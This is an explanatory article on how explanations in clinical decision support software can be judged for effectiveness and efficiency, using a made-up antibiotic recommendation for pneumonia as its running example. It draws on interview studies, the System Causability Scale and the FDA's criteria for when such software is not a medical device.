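# Effectiveness and efficiency of explanations in clinical decision support

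## Explanations in clinical decision support and two standards for judging them

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice for a decision about a particular patient's care. ONC's *Clinical Decision Support*, a page from the US government's health information technology office, lists alerts, order sets for specific conditions, patient summaries and diagnostic support as examples. The first systems, in the late 1950s, applied rules. According to *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025), by Gambetti, Han and colleagues, many current systems run a machine-learning model on the patient's electronic record and display the result, sometimes with an explanation.

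An explanation is whatever the tool shows about the reasons, data or limits behind its advice. It is meant to help the clinician decide well, but it also takes time and mental effort to use, so it is judged by two standards. Effectiveness is how much the explanation helps, and efficiency is how much time and effort it takes relative to that help.

### One recommendation, five explanations

A hypothetical tool recommends an antibiotic for adults who arrive at a hospital emergency department with community-acquired pneumonia, a lung infection caught outside hospital. Under *Community-acquired pneumonia (adults presenting to hospital)*, guidance from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), staff confirm the diagnosis, usually by chest X-ray, and start antibiotics within four hours of the patient's arrival. The choice of drug depends on the severity of the disease,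 the risk of complications, local resistance, recent antibiotic use and earlier microbiology results. For moderate disease, the first choice is amoxicillin, a penicillin, but patients with a penicillin allergy get doxycycline or clarithromycin.

The patient is a 71-year-old woman with moderate-severity pneumonia and a penicillin allergy on her record. The tool recommends doxycycline. Here is that one piece of advice with each of the main kinds of explanation (all the details are made up):

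| Kind of explanation | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A bar chart. The score for doxycycline starts from an average of 0.20 and ends at 0.81: penicillin allergy on record +0.52, amoxicillin three weeks ago +0.07, moderate severity +0.04, local resistance to doxycycline −0.02 |
| Marked image region | Her chest X-ray, with a patch of the right lower lung in colour |
| Similar case | An earlier patient with moderate pneumonia and a penicillin allergy, who took doxycycline and recovered |
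| Counterfactual | "With no penicillin allergy on record, the recommendation would be amoxicillin." |
| Written reasoning | "Amoxicillin is the usual first choice at this severity. The record lists a penicillin allergy, so doxycycline replaces it." |

Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it pushed the prediction up or down. SHAP, a common method, divides the gap between the average prediction and this patient's prediction among the inputs, which is why the bars in the table add up. The scores describe the model, not the disease. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, warn that SHAP and similar methods show correlations between inputs and outcomes but do not establish causes.

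The coloured X-ray explains a different step from the other four. It shows where the software found signs of pneumonia, but not why doxycycline is better than amoxicillin. Such heatmaps nonetheless dominate in imaging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Attribution methods, which include heatmaps, appeared in 37 of them. Example-based methods, which the reviewers define to include both prototypical cases and counterfactuals, appeared in 11.

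A counterfactual gives a change to the inputs, usually as small as possible, that would have changed the output. The one in the table takes a few seconds to read because it changes only one fact, but others are harder. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 hospital nurses and physicians the output of a model that predicts deterioration, with counterfactuals that altered three to five measurements at once. On a scale from −2 to +2, participants rated their understanding of the counterfactuals at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.88 for the attributions. Brankovic and colleagues doubt that counterfactuals suit intensive care, where time is short and mental load is high, though they value them for "what-if" reasoning.

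Written reasoning is the oldest form of explanation in clinical decision support. MYCIN, an early expert system, identified the bacteria behind severe infections, recommended antibiotics, and could show a trace of its inference steps. It never entered routine clinical use (Holzinger, Langs et al., 2019, *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*). Its trace recorded the reasoning it actually used, but when a developer adds a written explanation to an opaque model's output, there is no guarantee that the explanation matches the model's computation.

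### Effectiveness and efficiency

The two standards, effectiveness and efficiency, come from the study of usability. ISO 9241-11, the usability part of the International Organization for Standardization's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), defines effectiveness as the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals" and efficiency as the "resources used in relation to the results achieved". Typical resources are time, human effort, costs and materials. A third component of usability, satisfaction, concerns how far the user's responses to the product meet the user's needs and expectations. ISO confirmed in 2023 that this edition remains current.

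The goal of the antibiotic tool is for each patient to get the right drug, even when the tool's recommendation is wrong. Suppose the woman's recorded allergy was really an upset stomach after taking penicillin as a child. Then the reason for recommending doxycycline is false, and amoxicillin was probably the better choice. An effective explanation makes the doctor more likely to notice this error, without discouraging her from prescribing doxycycline when the allergy is real.

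Efficiency relates the resources used to the results achieved, so a two-second explanation that helps nobody is brief but inefficient. The 1998 edition related resources to the accuracy and completeness with which users reach their goals, and the current 2018 edition broadened this to results in general.

ISO also treats usability as an outcome of use, not an attribute of the product. Usability depends on the context of use, meaning the users, their goals and tasks, their resources and their environment. The same chart can be efficient for a pharmacist reviewing yesterday's prescriptions at a desk and useless to a junior doctor with a breathless patient. A vendor's claim that its explanations are "efficient" therefore means little unless the vendor specifies the users and the decision.

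### Causability and its scale

Holzinger and colleagues applied the ISO definition to medical explanations and distinguished explainability from causability. They use "explainability" for the system's technical task of highlighting the parts of the input and the model that contributed to a prediction. Causability, which they treat as a property of the person, is the degree to which an explanation gives a human expert the intended causal understanding in a particular context of use, judged by ISO's three components (effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction).

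The definition follows ISO's closely, except that ISO leaves the goal open and causability sets it as causal understanding. This goal is demanding for most current tools because, as Holzinger and colleagues point out, most machine-learning models contain no causal model, and someone would have to map what the model does onto what a doctor can understand. It also differs slightly from a hospital's goal. The doctor may understand that the allergy entry drove the recommendation and still not ask whether the entry is true. If the tool exists to improve prescribing, understanding is a means to that end, and effectiveness has to be judged by the prescription.

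Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, turned causability into a questionnaire, the System Causability Scale, on the model of a popular ten-item usability scale from 1986. The user rates ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50:

SCS = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀) / 50

The score can range from 0.2 to 1.0. Several items concern whether the user understood the explanations in the context of their work, needed support to do so, or found inconsistencies. Three other items conflict when a designer tries to raise them all.

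One of these items is whether the data included all relevant known causal factors, with sufficient precision and granularity. An easy way to get a high rating is to add information, which in the antibiotic tool would mean kidney function, previous cultures, the date and nature of the allergic reaction, and the local resistance figures with their sample sizes. But each addition could lower the rating on another item, whether the user received the explanations in a timely and efficient manner. The remaining item is whether the user could change the level of detail on demand. Putting the resistance figures behind a button could reduce the conflict between the first two items, but the doctor would then have to decide whether to press it before knowing what is there.

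Because the scale adds up the ratings, the total does not show this tension between including causal factors and efficiency. Holzinger, Carrington and Müller illustrate the scoring with one doctor's ratings of the Framingham Risk Tool, a long-established calculator of ten-year coronary risk. The doctor gave 5 for efficiency but only 3 for the inclusion of causal factors, and the ten ratings came to 43, a score of 0.86. If a developer added the missing factors, raising that rating from 3 to 5, and the longer display lowered efficiency from 5 to 3, the score would still be 0.86, even though the tool might be worse for use in an emergency department.

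There is also a statistical objection to the sum, which the scale's designers raise themselves. The ratings are ordinal, so the step from "disagree" to "neutral" need not equal the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", and it is not obvious that the ratings can be added. Brankovic and colleagues use similar ratings in their checklist for the relevance, coherence and actionability of an explanation, and say that their total is meaningful only as an overall impression of usability. *Modification and Validation of the System Causability Scale* applied the scale to treatment recommendations for urological cancers. Two specialists revised the items to suit such recommendations, but the study kept the ten-item sum. Anyone who buys a tool because of its SCS score should ask for the ten separate ratings.

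The ratings are also limited to the user's own impressions, and none of the ten statements is about whether the user's decision was correct.

### When the standards compete

Effectiveness and efficiency conflict because each item on the screen takes time to read for every patient but changes the decision for only some of them. Suppose the line on local resistance takes five seconds to read and changes the prescription for one patient in 200. Doctors then spend 1,000 seconds, about 17 minutes, reading it for each changed prescription. The line makes the explanation more effective but less efficient, and whether it is worth keeping depends on how much harm the wrong drug would have done and what else the doctor would have done with the 17 minutes.

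A small experiment shows the pattern, though imperfectly. Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *From Philosophy to Interfaces*, studied a bank's loan system rather than a clinical one. Paid participants recruited online read about a customer whose application the system had refused. One group of 48 saw a short fixed explanation listing the factors the customer would have to improve, and could search the web for anything else. The other group, of 49, saw the same explanation with clickable terms, each opening an overview arranged under questions such as why, how and what for. Everyone then answered seven questions about the decision and the system.

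The group with the richer explanation answered more questions correctly (p = 0.036). Its median time was roughly 120 seconds longer (p = 0.125), in a task that participants had expected to take about four minutes, and its satisfaction was lower (p = 0.245), but neither difference was statistically significant. Participants did find the richer version significantly more cumbersome (p = 0.004). Sovrano and Vitali suspect that payment played a part, since people paid to complete a test want to finish it. Clinicians are also in a hurry, though for different reasons, so the result is at least suggestive for them.

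The pattern did not recur in *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021), a follow-up with students that used the loan system again and added a heart disease predictor. The interactive version, which now also let users type their own questions, led to more correct answers than a static one for both systems, although only the loan result remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study detected no difference in time. Satisfaction rose along with effectiveness, more clearly for the loan system than for the heart predictor. The samples were small, with 40 usable participants for the heart predictor across three versions. The length of the static version, more than 50 printed pages per system, probably explains part of the interactive version's advantage, since the interactive tool found the relevant passage for users as well as giving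 them better answers.

The two standards agree when an explanation includes information irrelevant to the decision, because removing it saves time and makes the rest easier to find. Brankovic and colleagues recommend that dashboards for clinicians display only highly relevant variables that the clinician can act on. They give the example of a long hospital stay, which is associated with a higher risk of deterioration but which a clinician can do nothing about. Clinicians seem to want shorter explanations too. In the study by Brown and colleagues, 30 of 39 preferred an attribution chart with only the top few features to one with all of them. However, 18 of the 39 also wanted to see more than one type of explanation together, which adds back some of the reading that the shorter chart saves.

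*Prescribing a dose of transparency* found the same mixture in interviews with cardiovascular professionals. Participants praised SHAP charts as quick to read, and some then asked for normal ranges to be added, which is a reasonable request but would make the chart longer.

Pruning is harmless only when it removes irrelevant items, and an item's length is no guide to its relevance. In the antibiotic tool, the +0.04 for moderate severity can probably go, since the doctor has just assessed the severity herself. A note that the penicillin reaction was "stomach upset, age 6" takes about as long to read, but it is the only thing on the screen that could show her the allergy entry is wrong. That makes it a candidate for the minimum content, the information that has to stay however little time there is.

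## What a clinician must be told for a given decision

The minimum content of an explanation depends more on the decision than on the model. A model may use hundreds of inputs, and a full account of why it recommended doxycycline would include all of them, so a designer can't tell from the model alone what to leave out. The designer can tell from the decision, because the explanation must include whatever the doctor needs to catch the mistakes she could make in taking that particular action.

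### Describing the use case

A use case is a particular decision, made by a particular kind of clinician, in a particular setting. Five facts about it are enough to derive the content: the action that follows, the harm of each error, the time window, the user's expertise, and what the user can check without the tool. Here they are for two uses of the antibiotic tool:

| | Junior doctor in the emergency department | Pharmacist reviewing prescriptions next morning |
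|---|---|---|
| Action | Prescribe the first antibiotic | Continue, change or stop it |
| Harm of following wrong advice | The patient starts on a less suitable drug or, at worst, gets a penicillin despite a real allergy | The wrong drug continues for days |
| Harm of rejecting right advice | An allergic patient gets amoxicillin | A sound prescription changes for no reason |
| Time window | Short, with other patients waiting | Longer, with nothing due at once |
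| Expertise | Knows the usual treatment, less sure of alternatives and local resistance | Knows the drugs well, has not examined the patient |
| Can check unaided | What the patient says and how she looks | The whole record, including overnight results |

NICE allows four hours before the first dose, but that time also covers the X-ray, the blood tests and the queue, so the doctor has only a small part of it for reading a screen.

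Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice need separate rows because a doctor needs different information to avoid each. Seeing that a recorded "allergy" was a stomach upset may keep a doctor from following wrong advice, while seeing that an allergy is on record may keep a doctor from rejecting right advice. A designer who writes only "risk of error" will tend to think of one harm and forget the other.

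The last row probably shortens the list the most. For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024), Clark, Wragg and colleagues held two group interviews with seven intensive-care doctors and nurses at a teaching hospital in Bristol. (Staffing problems kept consultants, the most senior doctors, out of the study.) Participants stressed what they learn from the end of the bed, such as how ill the patient looks or whether a delirious patient needs constant attention, and said that the computer does not give them this. An explanation need not repeat what the doctor can see for herself, but she cannot see from the bedside which results the tool used, how old they were, or what kind of patient its developers tested it on.

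### The omission test

Once the use case is written down, the minimum content can be chosen. It includes every item whose omission could lead a competent clinician to follow wrong advice, or reject right advice, without noticing. Other items are optional, however interesting.

"Competent" means an ordinary member of the group in the use case, such as the junior doctor at the end of a shift, not the specialist who helped design the tool. "Without noticing" excludes anything the clinician would find out anyway before acting. "Could" refers to realistic cases, because someone can invent a patient for whom any item matters. Rarer cases count if the harm would be worse.

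The test is easier to apply if the designer starts from the possible errors rather than from the items. The advice may be wrong because an input is false or missing, because the patient is unlike those in the tool's validation, or because the doctor misunderstands the output. Right advice may also look wrong because it departs from habit. For each error, the designer looks for a fact that would expose it and asks whether the doctor would learn that fact in time without the tool. If every input is correct and the patient is typical but the model is still wrong, there may be no such fact to show, and the test adds no item.

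Developers cannot decide alone what a clinician must be told. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The experts found it hard to describe a model's limitations with only a developer's background, and one said that someone without clinical experience can hardly judge which limitations are critical. The experts recommended working across disciplines and watching for misuse during prototype testing and practice sessions.

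### What clinicians ask for

Interviews are the usual source of candidate items for an explanation, and one of their more consistent findings is that clinicians want different amounts of explanation for different decisions. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units, who were shown a prototype that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. One nurse said that a tool allocating beds may need less explanation than one diagnosing a pneumonia that could be confused with COPD, a chronic lung disease. The need differs because staff can notice and reverse a poor bed allocation more easily than a wrong diagnosis, which can look right for days.

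Six of the 14 participants raised the complexity of the patient or the decision in this way. Only two said that junior staff need explanations more, which is thin evidence for a claim that recurs across this literature. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) gave eight epilepsy physicians ten real cases of sudden loss of consciousness, with three kinds of short computer-generated argument for each diagnosis. In interviews afterwards, participants objected that the arguments took the same form whether a case was clear or ambiguous, and they also suggested more detail for less experienced doctors.

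Clinicians also want more explanation when the advice surprises them. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, an interview study about patients with several long-term conditions, 9 of 20 participants said they would be more confident in a recommendation if they knew the rationale, especially when the suggestion was unfamiliar. Rahman and colleagues likewise suggest that senior clinicians look at explanations mainly when the output differs from what they expected.

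Clinicians repeatedly ask for a statement of certainty. The epilepsy physicians rated many of the arguments as plausible but mostly would not have used them to explain a case to a colleague. One reason they gave was that they were not told how reliable the explanations were or how uncertain the prediction was. Six of the 14 Australian participants asked for the level of certainty and the potential for bias.

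Many of the other requests concern the limits of the advice. In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten intensive-care and emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. These clinicians wanted to know when a model might fall short, for instance because it had not used some part of the patient's history. They would accept a less accurate model if it was clear why it underperformed. The Dutch clinicians wanted to compare their patient with the patients in the training data and to know whom the developers had left out. One gave pregnancy and a body mass index over 30 as examples. They also wanted specific warnings, because the limitations sections in current documentation tend to be vague.

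*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of hospital staff who had seen or used such systems. Participants in nine studies wanted explanations so they could check the output, and participants in eight wanted information they could act on. Staff in several studies worried about unusual patients, and users of a malnutrition score pointed out that it ran at fixed times of day, when important data might not have arrived. In two studies participants cared only about the output and the values behind it, while in two others some participants also wanted to understand how the model worked in general.

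These requests for information conflict with some clinicians' fear of overload. Some of the epilepsy physicians wanted additions such as graphics and population statistics, while others feared that too much information would tax them or put them off the tool. The Bristol group wanted a basic summary with detail on demand. Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI*, come closest to stating how much information is enough. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts rate a list of statements and then rate a revised list. Thirty-nine clinicians, developers and theorists took part in one or both of the two rounds. In the second round, 94% rated it important that an explanation be informative, which the study defines as giving the "necessary and sufficient information to close the user's knowledge gap", and 91% rated it important to communicate uncertainty. Only 66% rated it important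 to fit the explanation to the user's available time, partly because participants thought this depended on the context, so the study classed it as desirable but not essential. It would surely be essential in an emergency department.

The definition is good, but it doesn't specify what the gap is or how to tell when it has closed. The omission test is one way to address the "necessary" half of the definition. The relevant gap is whatever prevents this clinician from noticing that the advice is wrong or seeing why it is right.

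In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 16 Dutch interviews in November and concluded that no fixed package of information lets all clinicians make sense of an AI system, because what one finds relevant another finds excessive. This is evidence against a standard explanation for all tools and users, but weaker evidence against a minimum for one use case. That minimum depends on the errors to be caught, and two doctors who prefer different explanations can still make the same error. If the doctors in one department differ greatly in what they know, however, the designer must either write for the less experienced ones or split the use case.

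### What stated needs cannot prove

The interviews show only what clinicians think would help them, and there are several reasons to expect that this differs from what actually would.

Some clinicians do not know what to ask for. Mingels and colleagues say that many of their participants lacked a deep understanding of AI, which may have limited how well they could express their needs, so the researchers also interviewed AI experts. The clinicians' wish to compare patients with the training data became concrete only after the interviewer showed them a sample document with a section on class imbalance (how unevenly different kinds of patient appear in the data). Such a need may be real, but if clinicians express it only after seeing an example, its absence from other interviews is weak evidence that clinicians don't have it.

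People also misjudge their own preferences. When the epilepsy physicians wrote explanations themselves, they often ruled out the alternative diagnoses, but they gave low ratings to computer explanations that did the same. The low ratings may reflect the quality of the computer's arguments, which participants found too unspecific. Still, a designer who looked only at what the physicians wrote would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who looked only at their ratings. These physicians also needed little help, since all eight agreed on the correct diagnosis in eight of the ten cases.

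Rahman and colleagues showed participants cases in which the prediction was correct and only the explanations differed. Participants were not much troubled by disagreement between explanations, provided the prediction was accurate. But a doctor at the bedside needs an explanation because she does not know whether the prediction is accurate. Interviews about correct predictions are therefore of little use for learning what information would expose a wrong one.

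Asking for an explanation only when the advice is surprising has a similar weakness. It mainly keeps doctors from rejecting correct advice, but wrong advice is most dangerous when it looks ordinary. Doxycycline for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy looks ordinary, so a doctor following this rule would not open the explanation even if the advice were wrong.

Finally, raters can call everything important because they don't have to choose between items. In the second round of the Delphi study, each attribute on the list was rated important by at least 65% of participants, so the ratings ruled none out. The studies are also not all independent. The two Dutch papers use the same set of interviews, and the Australian interviews contributed to the development of an evaluation checklist, so agreement between those interviews and the checklist is not separate evidence.

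In their reanalysis, Mingels and colleagues apply this criticism to their own earlier work, where they had assumed that more and better information would lead to safe use. Sociologists of science call this the deficit model, the idea that people hesitate over a technology because they lack knowledge, so the remedy is to supply it. Trust also depends on whether the tool is relevant to the work and whether the institution supports its use.

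The interviews are still a good source of candidate items and of accounts of how things go wrong, both of which the omission test uses. Experiments are needed to find out whether an item that passes the test changes any decisions.

### Does a validated tool need an explanation?

A more basic objection is that clinicians need no explanation from a well-validated tool. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) sets out the debate, including the philosopher Alex London's argument that doctors often cannot explain why their treatments work, and that researchers regularly find effective treatments before they understand the mechanism. Doctors prescribed aspirin long before they knew how it acted, and an early controlled trial showed that citrus fruit prevented scurvy in sailors before anyone could explain why.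 If a trial shows that the antibiotic tool picks the right drug more often than doctors do, it seems arbitrary to require an explanation of how it works when doctors prescribed aspirin without one.

Pierce and colleagues accept much of this. They argue that a clinician in a busy intensive care unit mostly needs to know that a recommendation is accurate, and that nobody could practise medicine while working out the underlying mechanism each time. They also describe a case in which a persuasive explanation was worse than none. Dopamine increases urine output, so doctors gave it to prevent acute kidney injury. The reasoning was physiologically sound, but trials linked the drug to more kidney injury and higher mortality, and doctors abandoned the practice.

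However, validation measures average performance. If a tool chose the right drug for 95 of every 100 patients in a careful trial, that would be a good reason to use it, but it would not help a clinician identify the other five. Pierce and colleagues likewise argue that accuracy justifies using a system across a group of patients but cannot identify its errors in an individual, and that the consequences may be serious for exceptional patients. The average also holds only while conditions stay the same. For example, a model that has learned to associate a lung disease with a type of X-ray machine may perform well in one hospital and badly in another.

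The comparison with drugs also supports the objection less than it first appears to. One difference, which Pierce and colleagues endorse, is that aspirin's mechanism stays constant while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Another difference, which seems more important in practice, is that doctors who prescribe a drug without knowing its mechanism still know its contraindications. The drug's label lists who should not take it, at what dose, and with what else. This is close to what the Dutch clinicians wanted for AI tools, and Mingels and colleagues cite drug labels as a model for clear warnings. As an example of what happens without such a label, they describe INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool that estimates the risk of recurrence in breast cancer patients who have finished curative treatment. It led to inadequate recommendations when it was used to guide the choice of first treatment.

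The objection is therefore only partly right. A clinician using a validated tool doesn't need to be told how the model computes its output, since knowing this would seldom help them catch an error. They do need to be told any facts that bear on whether this patient is an exception.

Even that assumes the doctor can recognise exceptions. If she overrides ten right recommendations for every two wrong ones she catches, her patients would do better if she were given no explanation and told to follow the tool. The reply is convincing only where she has, or can get, relevant information that the tool lacks, and the explanation points her to it. Clinicians believe they have such information. One of the Dutch doctors described entering an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old, to see how a more vital patient would respond to the treatment. That may be good judgment about an exception or a way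 to get a more welcome answer. He could not tell which from the tool's validation, because nobody validated it with false ages.

A validation figure also means little unless the doctor knows exactly what the model predicts. Pierce and colleagues cite a review of models that predict acute kidney injury, which found 44 definitions of the condition. For most of the models, the developers said they used the same international definition, but they interpreted it differently, and most left out urine output, the definition's most powerful prognostic criterion.

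### The minimum content of the antibiotic example

The same 71-year-old woman has moderate pneumonia and a penicillin allergy on her record, and the junior doctor is deciding what to prescribe. Suppose too that the tool searches only this hospital's records, and that its validation excluded patients with weakened immune systems. The test then gives the following results:

| Candidate item | Error that could pass unnoticed without it | In the minimum? |
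|---|---|---|
| Main reason: penicillin allergy on record | The doctor takes doxycycline for a mistake and prescribes amoxicillin to a patient who may be allergic | Yes |
| The recorded reaction | She accepts a false allergy | Yes |
| Amoxicillin three weeks ago | She misses evidence against the allergy | Yes |
| Kidney function | She gives the wrong dose of a drug that the kidneys clear | Only if the drug or dose depends on it |
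| Missing results | She assumes that the tool considered an earlier resistant infection | Yes, if they could change the drug |
| Patients outside the validation | She relies on a success rate that may not apply | Only if the patient may be one of them |
| Certainty | A near tie between two drugs looks like a clear choice | Only when the choice is close |
| Severity | The tool and the doctor assume different severities | No, if she entered it herself |

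Clinicians should be told the main reason for a recommendation chiefly to prevent underreliance. *An AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Antibiotic Therapy in Sepsis (KINBIOTICS)* gives some idea of how doctors react to antibiotic advice they find odd. In 19 interviews and three focus groups about a pilot system, approval depended heavily on whether the recommendation seemed plausible, and one respondent called the system's choice of piperacillin/tazobactam for a newly arrived patient "very far-fetched". Some of the pilot's recommendations were unsound, so scepticism was often right. A stated reason gives the doctor a better basis for judging a recommendation than whether it seems plausible.

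The explanation must give the model's actual reason, however. In their epilepsy study, Liedeker and colleagues took the two features that most influenced each prediction, then replaced any that experts had not listed as relevant to the diagnosis with a less influential feature from the list. This makes an argument read better, but it fails the omission test because it removes the sign that a model has relied on something irrelevant.

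The reason alone would not expose a false allergy. The recorded reaction could, because it prompts the doctor to ask the patient what happened.

The attribution chart ranks inputs by their influence on the model, which can differ from their value to a doctor checking the model's work. The amoxicillin prescription three weeks ago scored only +0.07, against +0.52 for the allergy, so a designer who kept only the largest bar would have removed it. But if the woman took the amoxicillin and had no reaction, she is probably not allergic to penicillin. If she took it and is now in hospital with pneumonia, that may be a reason to choose a different drug even if she isn't allergic. The doctor should therefore ask her about it.

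The minimum a doctor must be told can change from one recommendation to the next. Doctors reduce the dose of clarithromycin, the other alternative for this patient, when kidney function is very poor, but they usually leave the dose of doxycycline unchanged. The tool therefore has to show the kidney function line when it recommends clarithromycin but can omit it for doxycycline. This works only if the doctor knows what a missing line means. Otherwise, she may assume that the tool checked kidney function and found it irrelevant when it never checked, so the tool has to state when it lacked a kidney result that it needed.

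Missing results are common enough to matter. In *Decision support systems for antibiotic prescription in hospitals*, a survey of 118 hospital managers, 28% named delayed tests and laboratory results as the most important problem in antibiotic prescribing, second only to prescribers' lack of expertise (48%). The tool should list only the missing results that could have changed the choice of drug. For this patient, that includes earlier cultures, which may exist at another hospital.

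The tool was not validated for some patients, such as those taking drugs that suppress the immune system. If the record shows that a patient takes these drugs, the tool can warn the doctor or withhold its advice. The Dutch AI experts thought it safest to lock the software against such use, but the clinicians were divided. Some wanted to judge the scope themselves, and some expected colleagues to ignore another pop-up. If the record might omit the drugs, the tool cannot reliably detect when a warning is needed, so either the exclusion must be shown for every patient or the doctor must answer a question about it before the advice appears. In this example, the doctor answers the question, and the woman's immune system is normal.

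Clinicians often ask for a certainty score, but it is less useful than one might expect. The score of 0.81 for doxycycline depends on the allergy entry, and it would be just as high if that entry were wrong. A score helps when two drugs score almost the same, because the doctor then knows that she can reasonably use her own judgment to choose between them. For this patient, the explanation can omit the score.

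What remains is short:

*Doxycycline instead of amoxicillin: penicillin allergy on record. Recorded reaction: stomach upset, age 6. Amoxicillin prescribed three weeks ago, outcome not recorded. Cultures from other hospitals not available.*

The law may require more than this test does. The pharmacist on duty the next morning needs a different text. By then the patient has had the first doses, a new culture may have grown an organism, and the pharmacist has not met her. The text still needs the line about the recorded reaction, with a note of whether anyone has asked her about it. The time of the latest result the tool used also becomes essential, because the previous evening's advice may be out of date but look the same.

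## What regulators require an explanation to contain

In the United States, the information a tool gives clinicians about its advice helps determine whether the tool is legally a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria, one of which concerns explanation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance it issued on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. The criteria are law, but the guidance is not binding, so a vendor may meet them in some other way.

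### The four criteria

Software falls outside the definition of a device only if it meets all four:

1. Its purpose is not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
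4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

A tool that fails Criterion 1 is a device, however well it explains its recommendations. The antibiotic tool fails if it finds the pneumonia on the chest X-ray itself, as the version with the coloured patch does. A tool that takes the diagnosis from the radiologist's report can still qualify as non-device software.

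Criterion 3 affects how many drugs the tool should show. The FDA reads it as covering options for a professional to weigh, so a prioritised list of treatments qualifies but a single specific output does not. In January the agency added an exception. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements, which it calls enforcement discretion. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

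That resembles the invented tool, but the 71-year-old woman has two possible alternatives to amoxicillin, doxycycline and clarithromycin. A vendor who shows only doxycycline may therefore fall outside the exception. Listing both drugs, with doxycycline first, would be safer for the vendor but would give the doctor more to read.

### Reviewing the basis of the advice

For Criterion 4, the FDA recommends disclosing six kinds of information. The right-hand column shows what they might be for the antibiotic tool (again, the details are made up):

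| Information | Where it may appear | Antibiotic tool |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use, users and patients | Software or labelling | First antibiotic for adults with community-acquired pneumonia, for hospital doctors |
| Inputs, how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality they need | Software or labelling | Severity, allergies with the type of reaction, recent antibiotics, cultures |
| Method | Software or labelling | Machine-learning model that scores each suitable drug |
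| Data behind the method | Software or labelling | Adults from six hospitals, by age, sex and ethnicity |
| Validation results | Software or labelling | Success rate in patients from two other hospitals, none with a weakened immune system |
| What is known and unknown about this patient | Software output | Penicillin allergy on record, no cultures from other hospitals |

Labelling means the information that accompanies the product. The clinician must be able to access and understand it, but it need not appear on the screen beside the recommendation. Only the facts about the individual patient belong in the output, and the four-line note about doxycycline contains little else. So although the legal list is longer than the minimum content, it does not necessarily make the display longer.

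In January, the FDA added a warning about length, recommending that vendors avoid information overload by "prioritizing the most decision-relevant information and making additional detail available as appropriate". The FDA leaves the ranking to the vendor, and the omission test is one way to do it. Without such a test, a vendor could follow the recommendations and still leave out what matters most. For example, "Penicillin allergy on record" is relevant patient information, but the FDA does not specifically ask for the reaction behind the entry.

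Two of the FDA's examples show that whether a program meets Criterion 4 can depend on what it shows the clinician. Both programs rank approved treatments by searching a database of clinical studies for outcomes in similar patients, one for cancer chemotherapy and one for depression. The chemotherapy program meets the criterion because it identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, points out which studies best match the patient, and gives the warnings and contraindications from the drug's label. The depression program fails because it does not provide the full reports, identify the closest studies or show the warnings. Neither decision is urgent, and the FDA does not suggest that the depression program ranks treatments less accurately.

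In a third example, an algorithm recommends follow-up after a mammogram. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but the clinician cannot tell which facts it took from the record or the radiologist's report, whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. The FDA classes the algorithm as a device. A feature attribution chart could show the most influential variables, but the vendor would still have to disclose which facts the algorithm took and whether the validation data were independent.

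The same standard applies to large language models. The FDA's Aneesh Deoras said at a public meeting in March, published by the agency as *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that software using such a model may meet Criterion 4 if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis of its recommendations. He gave no separate test for the model's written reasoning. A fluent rationale that does not match how the model reached its answer would hardly count as the basis, but a clinician would have trouble detecting the mismatch.

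Criterion 4 concerns whether the clinician is able to review the advice. In its favourable examples, the FDA expects the professional to have enough time and training to understand the guidelines or studies behind the recommendation. A clinician with both may still accept the first drug on the list without reviewing it, and experiments are needed to show whether explanations prevent this. The agency notes that developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the criterion, but Deoras said the agency has no specific recommendations on what such testing should show. A buyer should ask a vendor who claims to meet Criterion 4 whether anyone has watched clinicians try to find a wrong recommendation.

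### Decisions with no time for review

The FDA considers that software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" does not meet Criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the advice. The agency connects this with automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a suggestion because it came from a machine. The clinician may follow wrong advice or fail to act because no prompt appeared. The FDA holds that urgency increases the bias, since the user has less time to consider other information.

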